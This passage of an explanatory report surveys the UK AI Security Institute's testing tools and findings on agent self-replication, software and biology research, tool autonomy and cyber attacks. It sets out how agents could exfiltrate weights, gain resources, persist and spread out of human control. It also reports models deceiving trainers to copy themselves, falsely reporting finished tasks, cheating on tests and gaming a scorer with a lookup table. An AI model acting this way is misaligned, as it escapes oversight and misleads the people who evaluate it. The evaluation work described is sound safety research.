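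Finding these cases can change how testers interpret a score, since a zero caused by a refusal doesn't measure ability. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* (2026) describes the transcripts as a way to learn why and how often an agent failed. The institute has used transcripts to find cheating in its own cyber tests.

The model that reads the transcripts can also make mistakes, such as missing a subtle refusal or classifying a discussion of cheating as cheating. Testers therefore need to check some of its answers against their own reading before they rely on its totals.

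In October 2026 the institute released Transect, an open-source tool for following long agent runs in detail. It helps users trace what an agent did, decide which parts to examine more closely and check their interpretation against the original transcript. Scout is instead suited to asking the same question about thousands of runs.

### Ready-made tests and the systems behind them

In November 2024 the institute began publishing Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for others to run. It started with dozens of tests and had grown to more than 200 by June 2026, covering subjects including coding, reasoning, general knowledge and agent tasks. Researchers who use the same version of a test avoid many small differences in prompts and scoring that would otherwise affect their results.

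Cyber tests took more work to set up. AISI found that developers of each new test had to build a sandbox, connect an agent to a model and write the programs to run everything, which left them less time to design the simulated systems for the agent to attack. Each team also did this differently, which made it hard to share tests or reproduce results. AISI developed Inspect Cyber to standardise this work.

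In June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of the equipment that a testing organisation needs. The Playbook has five layers:

- "Evaluate" covers Inspect and the tests themselves.
- "Isolate" covers sandboxes and how to match them to the risk of a test.
- "Connect" covers the system between researchers and model providers, which keeps a record of requests and controls costs.
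- "Run" covers the computers, data and software that researchers use from day to day.
- "Scale" covers the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models.

Organisations can adopt one layer or use all five as a plan for their own testing platform. The institute published code for some layers and explained its approach to the others. This could save a new testing body a lot of time, although it would still need access to models and enough computing power to run them.

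### Who uses Inspect

The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses Inspect for its tests. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it built its own transcript review system on Inspect because it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* adds that AI reviewers can help find measurement faults as agents work on longer tasks.

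METR built a platform called Hawk around Inspect. METR treats the program that runs Inspect's loop as trusted and keeps the credentials for AI models away from the agent. Testers can choose how tightly to isolate each task, even within the same test, so giving one task internet access does not give it to the others. At the strict level, they can let an agent reach either sites they name or the whole internet.

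Apollo Research replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial, according to AISI. Apollo said Inspect had features, such as secure sandboxes for agents, that would have taken Apollo months to build, and it now writes all its new tests on Inspect. AISI also helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its sandbox plug-ins.

More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code by June 2026. Outside groups also maintain companion packages, and AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists tools for charts, experiment tracking and studying agents' behaviour. This shows that the project is active, but not how many organisations rely on it. Better evidence of its use comes from CAISI and METR, whose documentation describes Inspect as part of the systems they use for their own tests.

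If several testing bodies use Inspect, a fault in it could affect all their results in the same way. Their results would then seem to confirm each other independently, when they agreed partly because of the shared fault. Open code makes such faults easier to find, and Inspect's many users have a reason to look for them.

### Comparable scores and valid tasks

A common framework lets researchers test different models in the same way. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the institute's researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used one simple agent, built in Inspect, to test six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Within each benchmark, the models had the same budget and instructions.

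The researchers ran each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the agent learned whether each answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how much credit it had earned. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Because the rest of the setup was the same, the researchers could attribute differences between the conditions to the feedback more confidently than if they had compared separate studies.

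Even so, McFadyen and colleagues warn that testing models under the same conditions does not necessarily show the most each can do. A model that does badly may lack the ability, or the shared setup may fail to bring it out. The same setup may also favour some models. For example, the agents in the joint tests of 2024 were adjusted for Claude and may have favoured it.

Scores from a well-known benchmark run in Inspect are not always comparable with published scores on that benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and gave the models much larger budgets than usual, so they caution against comparing their scores on the five benchmarks directly with published ones.

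Inspect also cannot determine whether a task measures what its writer intended. In the capture-the-flag example, the scorer only checks whether the answer contains the right flag, so an agent that found the solution online would get the same score as one that worked it out. If a fault in the container made the flag impossible to reach, every model would score zero on every attempt, and the results would look consistent. To find such problems, testers must read transcripts, have a person try the task, and check that it requires the skills they want to measure.

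## Tests of whether agents could copy themselves, 2025

On 22 April 2025 AISI announced RepliBench, a set of tests built in Inspect. The tests measure the abilities an agent would need to copy itself across the internet without human help, which researchers call autonomous replication.

A company can normally stop a model by switching it off in its own data centre, but this would not stop copies running on computers the company didn't know about. Anyone trying to stop them would have to find every copy, because any one left running could copy itself again. In its *RepliBench* announcement, AISI says the harm could range from a nuisance, such as a stubborn spam bot, to costly cyber attacks, and could be especially hard to reverse. Palisade Research's paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all treat self-replication as a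 key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI.

AISI also pointed to experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of their developer's control. In one, Anthropic's researchers trained a model by rewarding behaviour that conflicted with its values. The model deceived its trainers and tried to copy itself elsewhere, which would have preserved those values. AISI reasoned that escaping human oversight would help an AI system pursue many goals, so the main barrier to replication might be a lack of ability.

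### Four abilities

Earlier tests had covered only parts of the process, such as whether an agent could copy a model between machines, though some researchers had claimed that their tests showed more. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of one such claim, calls the task in that test "rather trivial". The agent mostly had to copy a running version of itself to another file system. This took about 30 steps of coding and typing commands, and models already did both well.

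AISI divided the problem up with a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a system could fail. Engineers start with the failure, such as a reactor losing its coolant, list its possible causes, and then break down each cause in the same way. Some causes must occur together, while others are enough on their own. For example, the coolant might stop only if the main pump and the backup both fail, but either a power cut or a broken part could stop the main pump.

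The institute identified four abilities an agent would need to replicate autonomously. It divided each ability into smaller parts until it reached skills it could test.

| Ability | What the agent must do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining model weights | Copy a model's weights out of a protected environment | Move weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run copies | Open a cloud computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks |
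| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies on other computers | Make a copy that can then make a further copy |
| Persistence | Keep access to those computers and stay out of human control | Build a system for managing a network of machines to a fixed specification |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them, and a powerful enough computer, can run the model.

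The tree ends in 20 families of related tasks. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The summary of *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, gives 86.

All the tests ran in sandboxes, and where possible AISI simulated outside services, such as payment companies and cloud providers, so agents didn't have to open real accounts or move real money. But a simulated cloud provider may be easier to deal with than a real one, which can change its website, block suspicious payments or ask a customer for more information.

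### The first results

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in the first tests. Its pass@10 score (the chance of at least one success in ten attempts) was above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest variants.

These figures show that the model had some success at a wide range of tasks, but not that it was reliable. Allowing ten attempts is fair if an agent can fail without consequences, but too generous if it would lose its access after a single mistake.

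Models did best on tasks with clear interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency. Black and colleagues also found that models could write programs that spread themselves and copy weights out when the security was simple. Models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

Identity checks were one of the main obstacles. Banks and other financial companies use "know your customer" checks to confirm who is opening an account. In AISI's simplified version, the agent had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. Every model failed, often because it tried to draw the card with basic graphics code. AISI expected later models to score substantially higher because better image generators had come out since the tests.

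Models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running, and to get weights past more realistic security. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not a credible threat, but could soon be able to replicate if they improved in these areas or had human help. For instance, a person could pass an identity check for an agent, though the agent would then not be acting entirely alone.

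### What a failed step proves

AISI wanted RepliBench to support safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. One kind of safety case argues that a system can't cause a certain harm because it lacks the ability. AISI published a template for such arguments about cyber attacks in November 2024, and RepliBench extends the approach to replication. If an agent lacks an ability that replication requires, it can't replicate on its own, and testers can establish this without testing the whole process.

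This argument works only if replication requires the missing ability. An agent that can't set up a working copy on any computer cannot replicate, however good it is at raising money. But an agent that fails an identity check might still be able to pay in cryptocurrency or break into someone else's computers. An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, because anyone can download them.

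Some agents might not need to copy weights. *Personality self-replicators* points out that about 50 kilobytes of text files define OpenClaw and similar agents. A copy of those files on a new machine could connect to a model that a company runs elsewhere. Such copies would be easier to stop, since the company could cut off their access to the model, but strong security around the weights would not prevent them from spreading. AISI limits its conclusion to "the model we are considering", meaning its account of how replication would work.

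An agent may also fail a task it is capable of because of how it was tested. The AI Security Institute often cannot train models further and doesn't always build a special scaffold for them, so its scores may understate what the models can do. Some models in the RepliBench tests also refused tasks or falsely reported finishing them. A safety case based on failures therefore needs evidence that the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. The identity checks show that it also needs new tests as models and tools improve.

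### The December 2025 update

The institute published newer results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but the 60% is not comparable with the first results because it is an average success rate on 11 families. The earlier figures counted the families, out of 20, in which an agent passed a threshold after ten attempts. An agent could pass that threshold in most families and still have a low average.

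The relative difficulty of the stages had changed little. The five top-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025 did better at the early stages of obtaining computing power and money than at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

Researchers outside the institute found similar weaknesses. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that rates whether a model can copy itself and, separately, whether the replication can persist in different computing environments. The paper reports significant obstacles to persistent replication, including trouble keeping track of earlier information and making decisions when several agents work together.

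As of late October 2026, the institute's blog listed no newer replication results, so its latest published figures come from models available in summer 2025. These figures are weak evidence about current models, because the institute has since seen agents break into simulated networks that no model could breach in 2025.

### From single steps to a whole chain

Even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The benchmark tests the steps separately, but a model would have to combine them in a real attempt.

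Suppose replication takes four steps and an agent succeeds at each one 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13, or 13%

The steps may not be independent, though. The chance of completing all of them is 60% if the same attempts succeed at every step, and zero if every attempt fails at least one. A score of 60% on each step is consistent with any of these cases, so the separate scores don't determine how often the whole chain would work.

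A chain also has difficulties that separate tests leave out, because the agent starts each step from whatever it left behind at the previous one, not from a position the testers prepared. It might, for example, install a copy incorrectly and not discover the mistake until the copy has to do something.

If the four steps are independent, allowing the agent up to three tries at each raises its chance of completing them all from 13% to about 77%. But each failed attempt could alert a bank, a cloud provider or the owner of a computer. In the real world, an agent would have to complete the steps undetected, which RepliBench's scores for separate steps do not measure.

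Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another group's study in which an agent found weaknesses in about 80% of cases, exploited about 53% of those, and then copied itself in 88% of the cases that remained. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 37% for the full attack. The last rate would probably have been lower if the researchers hadn't given the agent ready-made tools for copying itself.

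To spread, copies must also last long enough to make more copies. If each copy produces fewer than one lasting successor on average before someone shuts it down, the population will eventually die out.

### Complete chains in 2026

In May 2026, Palisade Research reported the first test in which an AI model broke into another computer and set up a working copy of itself there. The copy could then break into another machine and do the same. Earlier studies had given the agent access to the target computer from the start.

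Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Among older models, Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5 in none. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In one run, the Qwen model spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes for each successful move.

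This is much stronger evidence that the steps can work together than separate component scores are. It does not show that the same agents could get into well-protected systems. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that the researchers chose deliberately vulnerable targets. Qwen's weights are also public, so the test did not involve stealing weights from a company trying to protect them.

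Anthropic tested whether AI models could replicate without a data centre. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied small models that might run on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. One model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them, a weakness that a benchmark can miss if it tests each step separately.

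GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did complete a simplified chain. It reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). With only five trials, the success rate is imprecise (95% Wilson interval 38% to 96%). Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

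Copies could also benefit from the experience of earlier ones. When small models left notes for their successors, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A test that always starts with a fresh agent would not measure this improvement.

Anthropic expects such a system to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. Still, if the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month.

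Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had designed the experiment to succeed. According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The last point seriously limits the result, since getting into a machine may be the hardest part. Palisade's agents did have to break in, which partly answers the objection, but their targets were deliberately vulnerable.

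### Whether an agent would try

The agents in RepliBench, Palisade's test and Anthropic's network test were all told what to do, so the tests measured only whether agents could replicate. As of December 2025 the institute had no evidence of a spontaneous attempt. The experiments it had cited in April showed that some models would try to escape control in particular scenarios, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

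*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a more direct test of this question. The agent manages a service that runs on a group of computers, and its instructions never mention replication. The researchers watch whether problems such as heavy demand or a shortage of computing power lead it to copy itself. The tasks are achievable and resemble real work, so the agent has a reason to act without being told to replicate.

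Testers would have to interpret copying carefully, because running more copies of a service is a normal response to heavy demand, and an administrator might want the agent to do it. A copy would be more worrying if the agent lacked permission to make it, hid it or kept it running after someone told it to stop. Testers can look for those signs by checking the agent's permissions and reading its transcript, as well as counting the copies.

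## Software and research tasks, from the 2025 trends report on

AISI published the December 2025 replication scores in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of its test results. Until then it had mostly shared its findings within government and with AI companies. It said it was publishing them because AI was developing so quickly that the public needed data to follow it.

The report draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models, all released between 2022 and October 2025. Besides software and research tasks, it covers self-replication, cyber attacks and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). AISI pooled the results to show general trends and didn't name the models or companies, so readers can't compare two products or check a score against another tester's result for the same model. Many of the charts show the best score any model had achieved by each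 date, which lets readers see how fast the best models improved.

### Limits of the trends report

The AI Security Institute calls the report a snapshot and warns readers not to treat it as a forecast. Its tests leave out the delays, costs and technical problems of fitting a model into an organisation's existing systems, so an agent with a high score might still be of little use at work. But the scores may also be too low, because the institute gave models less computing power than they could have used.

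The dates on the charts are another source of error. The institute plots each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later version. If a model came out in January 2024 and the institute tested an improved version from that August, the chart would show the improved score in January, seven months before that version came out. This makes the older scores look too high and progress look slower than it was.

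The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions of the report, but as of late November 2026 its blog listed no second one. It has instead published newer findings on single subjects. For example, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks whether monitors can still catch agents that do something undesirable. The report's figures for software tasks date from mid-2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

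### Software tasks of an hour or more

In late 2023 the best models succeeded in less than 5% of attempts at software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 the best models succeeded in more than 40%, according to the AI Security Institute. Its joint tests with its American counterpart in late 2024 produced scores between these two figures, although on a different mix of tasks.

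The institute describes the tasks as "well-scoped", so the agent knows from the start what it has to produce. A programmer at work often has to work that out first, for instance by asking a customer what a vague complaint means. The institute also used experts' estimates of how long each task would take, rather than timing people doing them. If the experts overestimated, some of the "hour-long" tasks would take people less than an hour.

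*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), published by METR on 20 November 2026, gives more recent results. METR measures time horizons at a 50% success rate. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour.

| Period | Tester | Result for the best models |
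|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | AISI | Under 5% success on software tasks of an hour or more |
| March 2025 | METR | 50% success on tasks of about an hour |
| Mid-2025 | AISI | Over 40% success on software tasks of an hour or more |
| November 2026 | METR | 50% success on tasks of up to 27 hours |

The two organisations use different tasks, so the rows do not form a single trend. But their 2025 results are broadly similar, which makes it less likely that either set of tasks was unusually easy. The 2025 figures are now far behind the 27 hours in the last row, which is more than three working days for a skilled person. In 2025, tasks that took a skilled person an hour were still difficult for the best models.

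### What the scaffold adds

Part of the progress in software came from scaffolds. The institute studied their effect on performance on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

The AI Security Institute tracked how the best score by a model in a minimal scaffold compared over time with the best score by any agent using the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffold gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

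That wording could mean a rise of 40 percentage points or a proportional rise of 40%. If the minimal agent solved 30% of the problems, the better one would solve 70% on the first reading and 42% on the second. Either way, someone who tested models only in a minimal scaffold would have seriously underestimated what agents could do.

For most of the period, a new model in a minimal scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models. Scaffolds matter for safety testing because people can keep improving an agent after the institute has tested the model inside it. They can also save computing. In one cyber experiment, the institute's best scaffold reached the same score as a basic one with about 13% of the tokens.

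The comparison may exaggerate how much a scaffold would help on unfamiliar work. SWE-bench is public, so developers can tune their scaffolds to it, and the institute's second record uses the best result from any of them.

By the time of the report, the gap had narrowed. The institute offered several possible explanations but could not tell which was right. Newer models may need less help, because their developers train them to plan and to correct themselves. The benchmark may have become too easy, since two agents that solve nearly every task must have similar scores. Or developers may not yet have had time to build good scaffolds for the newest models, in which case the gap would widen again.

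### AI research tasks

AI research consists largely of programming, so progress in software also affects how far AI could speed up its own development. The institute tests for this with simplified research tasks, but it has published very little about them. The trends report shows the scores in one summary chart but does not describe the tasks or discuss the results, so readers can't tell what kind of research an agent had to do.

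METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence from inside a company. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to confidential information about its work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

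Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR was free to share its main findings about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is still useful because it concerns real research. A benchmark can show that an agent can improve a small model, but not whether a company using many such agents makes faster progress.

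### Research agents in biology

The trends report also covers tests of agents on computer work in biology. One task was to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. The design is a text file, which an agent can produce without a laboratory. The AI Security Institute gave models web search and standard biology software.

By 2025, models could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even when the instructions didn't name the sequences or say where to look. They still struggled to complete a design, sometimes joining the sequences in the wrong order, for example. But the institute thought a specialist with such an agent might do a job in days that used to take weeks.

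In October 2026 the institute published a much harder test, built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The test measured whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools, specialised models that design molecules or proteins. Some developers of these tools keep their code private to sell access or prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that controls on access may not work if an agent can recreate a private tool from public information.

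In the test described in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), each agent received training data and either the summary or the full text of the paper about a tool. It then had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to design, train and submit its own model. A separate machine scored the submission on data the agent had never seen, which made cheating harder.

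The researchers chose three tools. The simplest was an unnamed commercial program that designs drug-like molecules. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of building blocks for a protein of a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, the most complex, generates the shapes. A score of 100% means the agent's version did as well as the original on one chosen measure. The table gives average scores from three attempts in which the agent had the full paper.

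| Model | Molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (by copying) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

Claude Opus 5 beat the original ProteinMPNN on the chosen measure, but its version is not necessarily a better tool. The agents knew which measure would count and could focus on it, while the original developers had wider aims. On the molecule tool, every agent scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between them.

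No model clearly succeeded with RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 100% because it submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a model that generates new ones. In Claude's two best attempts, nearly all the structures lacked a common feature that almost all of RFdiffusion3's structures have, which may have made it easier to score well.

These failures are hard to interpret because the task may have been impossible in the time allowed. The original RFdiffusion3 training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours. The original ProteinMPNN code reached 89% under the same conditions, and three of the four agents averaged more than that when they had the full paper.

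Agents might also have remembered the tools from their training. An AI model that read the transcripts found clear or possible signs of this in 24 of 72 attempts, and 17 of those were attempts at ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools. The results for the molecule tool are better evidence that agents can work from a description, because its code has never been public and only three of the 24 attempts at it showed such signs, but it was also the easiest of the three to match.

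In the main test, all four models ran in the same simple loop in Inspect. To see whether this lowered their scores, Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on ProteinMPNN with commercial scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored within 1.6 percentage points of their results in the simple loop. Kimi K3's score with the full paper fell from 71.9% to zero in Claude Code, probably because it had trouble calling the tools. The comparison is weak evidence because the researchers made only one attempt with each combination, but it suggests that the large advantage specialised scaffolds had in 2024 may no longer hold for the strongest models.

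An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Rebuilding a tool used to take a team of specialists, so the low cost is a problem for developers who rely on keeping their code private. Their training data may be easier to protect. The agents in this test received the data ready to use; otherwise they would have had to find or produce their own. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore suggest looking further at controls on data.

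The test also gives some idea of how well agents can do AI research, because they had to design and train machine learning models from a written description. The researchers expect the same skills to help agents create new biological tools.

### What experts thought was missing

In 2025 the institute also asked experts what still prevented AI from automating most intellectual work. For *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues interviewed experts, reviewed published research and held a workshop for the institute's own staff. They judged that, as of September 2025, AI systems lacked the general abilities needed to automate such work on a large scale.

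According to AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the interviewers mostly chose experts who thought larger versions of existing language models would eventually be enough, because AISI wanted to study what could happen fairly soon. Experts who think AI needs a fundamentally different design might have named other obstacles.

Models had improved more slowly at work that depends on judgement than at mathematics and programming, because such work is harder to check. A program can test whether code runs or a calculation is right, which gives developers a clear signal for training models. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear, and people may still disagree about what caused them.

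People also still did better than agents on tasks that took more than a few hours. AISI warned that this could change soon, and METR's results show that it did, at least for software tasks with checkable answers.

The judgement problem has lasted longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 tests. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's 27-hour figure therefore can't be applied to all work that takes 27 hours.

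The experts also mentioned reliability, since a model often sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Real workplaces add difficulties such as interruptions, unclear priorities and other people. For example, when Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine, the model failed to make a profit.

Some interviewees thought AI would have to keep learning after its release, as a new employee does. A model can read a long briefing before each task, but reading it does not change the model. Others thought longer briefings, or quick ways to adapt a model to a job, might be enough.

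Most of the experts thought AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major weakness. The 2025 systems they were judging tended to recycle existing ideas when researchers asked them to write papers. Some experts considered this a serious obstacle to AI that improves AI. METR's work at Anthropic suggests the obstacle has been smaller than they feared, since AI was probably already responsible for most of the acceleration there a year later.

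### How much autonomy people give agents

The harm agents could cause also depends on what people let them do. To study this, the institute looked at the tools developers publish for agents. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending a payment.

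For the trends report, the AI Security Institute collected 27,899 public listings of such servers and identified more than 1,000 that dealt with finance. An AI model sorted these into five levels of autonomy based on what they would let an agent do, and people reviewed its classifications. An agent might read and analyse financial data at the lower levels, and could carry out transactions, such as moving assets or trading, at the top two.

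Between December 2024 and July 2025, the top two levels made up a growing share of new finance servers, with the sharpest rise in the final month. The institute called this an early sign that people were giving AI more power to act in finance. But it counted the servers developers had published, which doesn't show whether anyone used them, and it did not check whether they worked as advertised.

In a later, larger study, *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein began with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and Smithery, an MCP directory, then used an AI model to remove those that were not really servers and left out any without clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers, most of which offered several tools.

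The AI model then divided the tools into three types. Perception tools let an agent read or find information, reasoning tools help it analyse or plan, and action tools let it change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 81% of them. Stein estimated use from the number of times people had downloaded the servers, but these figures existed for only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total.

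The number of public tools rose from about 5,000 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, while monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the study, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting share as 24%.

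Software and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers for such work received 90% of the downloads. Most action tools supported jobs of medium importance, such as managing computer systems. Stein measured importance with an American survey in which workers rate the consequences of their decisions. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than its high stakes would predict, but the pattern behind that prediction is weak and explains only about 3% of the differences between occupations.

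The simple count of payment tools is more convincing. Stein found 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Many dealt in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse. The institute did this work with the Bank of England, which wants to know how agents might affect the financial system.

AI coding agents were also helping to build many of the tools. The share of new servers showing signs of this rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Stein could only detect AI that had left a label in the project's records.

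Download figures are a weak measure of use because they count installations, and one installation might lead to thousands of uses or none. A developer whose agent starts on a fresh machine every day may download the same server every day. Companies that keep their own copy of a server, or connect to one over the internet, may not appear in the figures. Stein therefore warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

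The method also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools for reading files and one for deleting them, each download adds nine uses of perception tools and one of an action tool, even if the agent only deleted files. The 65% figure could therefore be too high or too low. A few very popular servers also strongly influence the results. Registered companies published less than 5% of the tools, but their servers received more than half of all downloads.

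Stein partly checked the download figures against Smithery's usage counts. Computing tools made up about 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download figures seem to somewhat overrepresent software developers. Action tools' share of downloads rose even more steeply among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, which suggests that hobby projects did not cause the rise.

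Public listings are weak evidence of autonomy for a more basic reason, which is that they don't show how closely people supervise an agent. Two companies might install the same payment tool, but one might require a person to approve every transfer while the other lets the agent pay anyone without approval. Stein cites a survey of people who run agents in which 68% restricted how long their agents could act alone, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. The listings also omit tools that companies build for their own use, which may include some of the most powerful.

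Public tools can give regulators early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Such warnings may become less useful as general-purpose tools spread. A payment tool has an obvious purpose, but an agent could use a web browser to read the news or to empty a bank account. An agent that writes its own tools as needed may never publish them.

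## Autonomous cyber attack tests, 2025 to 2026

The tools that let an agent do useful work on a computer can also let it attack other people's computers. AISI has tested agents' ability to carry out such attacks since 2023. Its capture-the-flag tasks each test a few security skills, while its cyber ranges test whether an agent can combine many steps to take over a simulated network.

### Four levels of difficulty

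AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. The full set has 96 tasks, and it uses 70 of them to compare new models with older ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of tasks at each level.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little security experience | 18 |
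| Apprentice | One to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | More than ten years | 8 |

The tasks include finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography. The levels describe how hard a task is for people. Some tasks need long experience because they depend on obscure knowledge, which a model may have learned in training. A model that solves expert tasks therefore doesn't necessarily have an expert's other skills.

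According to the AI Security Institute, the best models had reached a 50% success rate on apprentice tasks by late 2025, up from less than 9% in late 2023. The institute has not always defined the apprentice level the same way. One summary of these results describes apprentice tasks as needing less than a year's experience.

No model had completed an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% for apprentice tasks, because the institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on the two hardest levels and 2.5 million on the easier ones. The institute also had few expert tasks, and in a set of eight, each task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the average.

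### What a better scaffold adds

The institute's staff also spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model to see how much more the model could do. They changed the agent's instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks.

The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same token limit. The AI Security Institute also found that the model needed only 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate. At a fixed price per token, an attacker could then make nearly eight attempts for the price of one. The work took only two weeks, so a skilled attacker could probably make similar gains.

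The institute's account does not make clear whether staff scored the scaffold on the same tasks they had used to improve it. The main text calls the scored tasks a "development set", but the note to the chart describes the tasks used for tuning as a separate set. If the tasks were the same, the 10-point gain probably overstates how much the scaffold would help on new ones.

### The two cyber ranges

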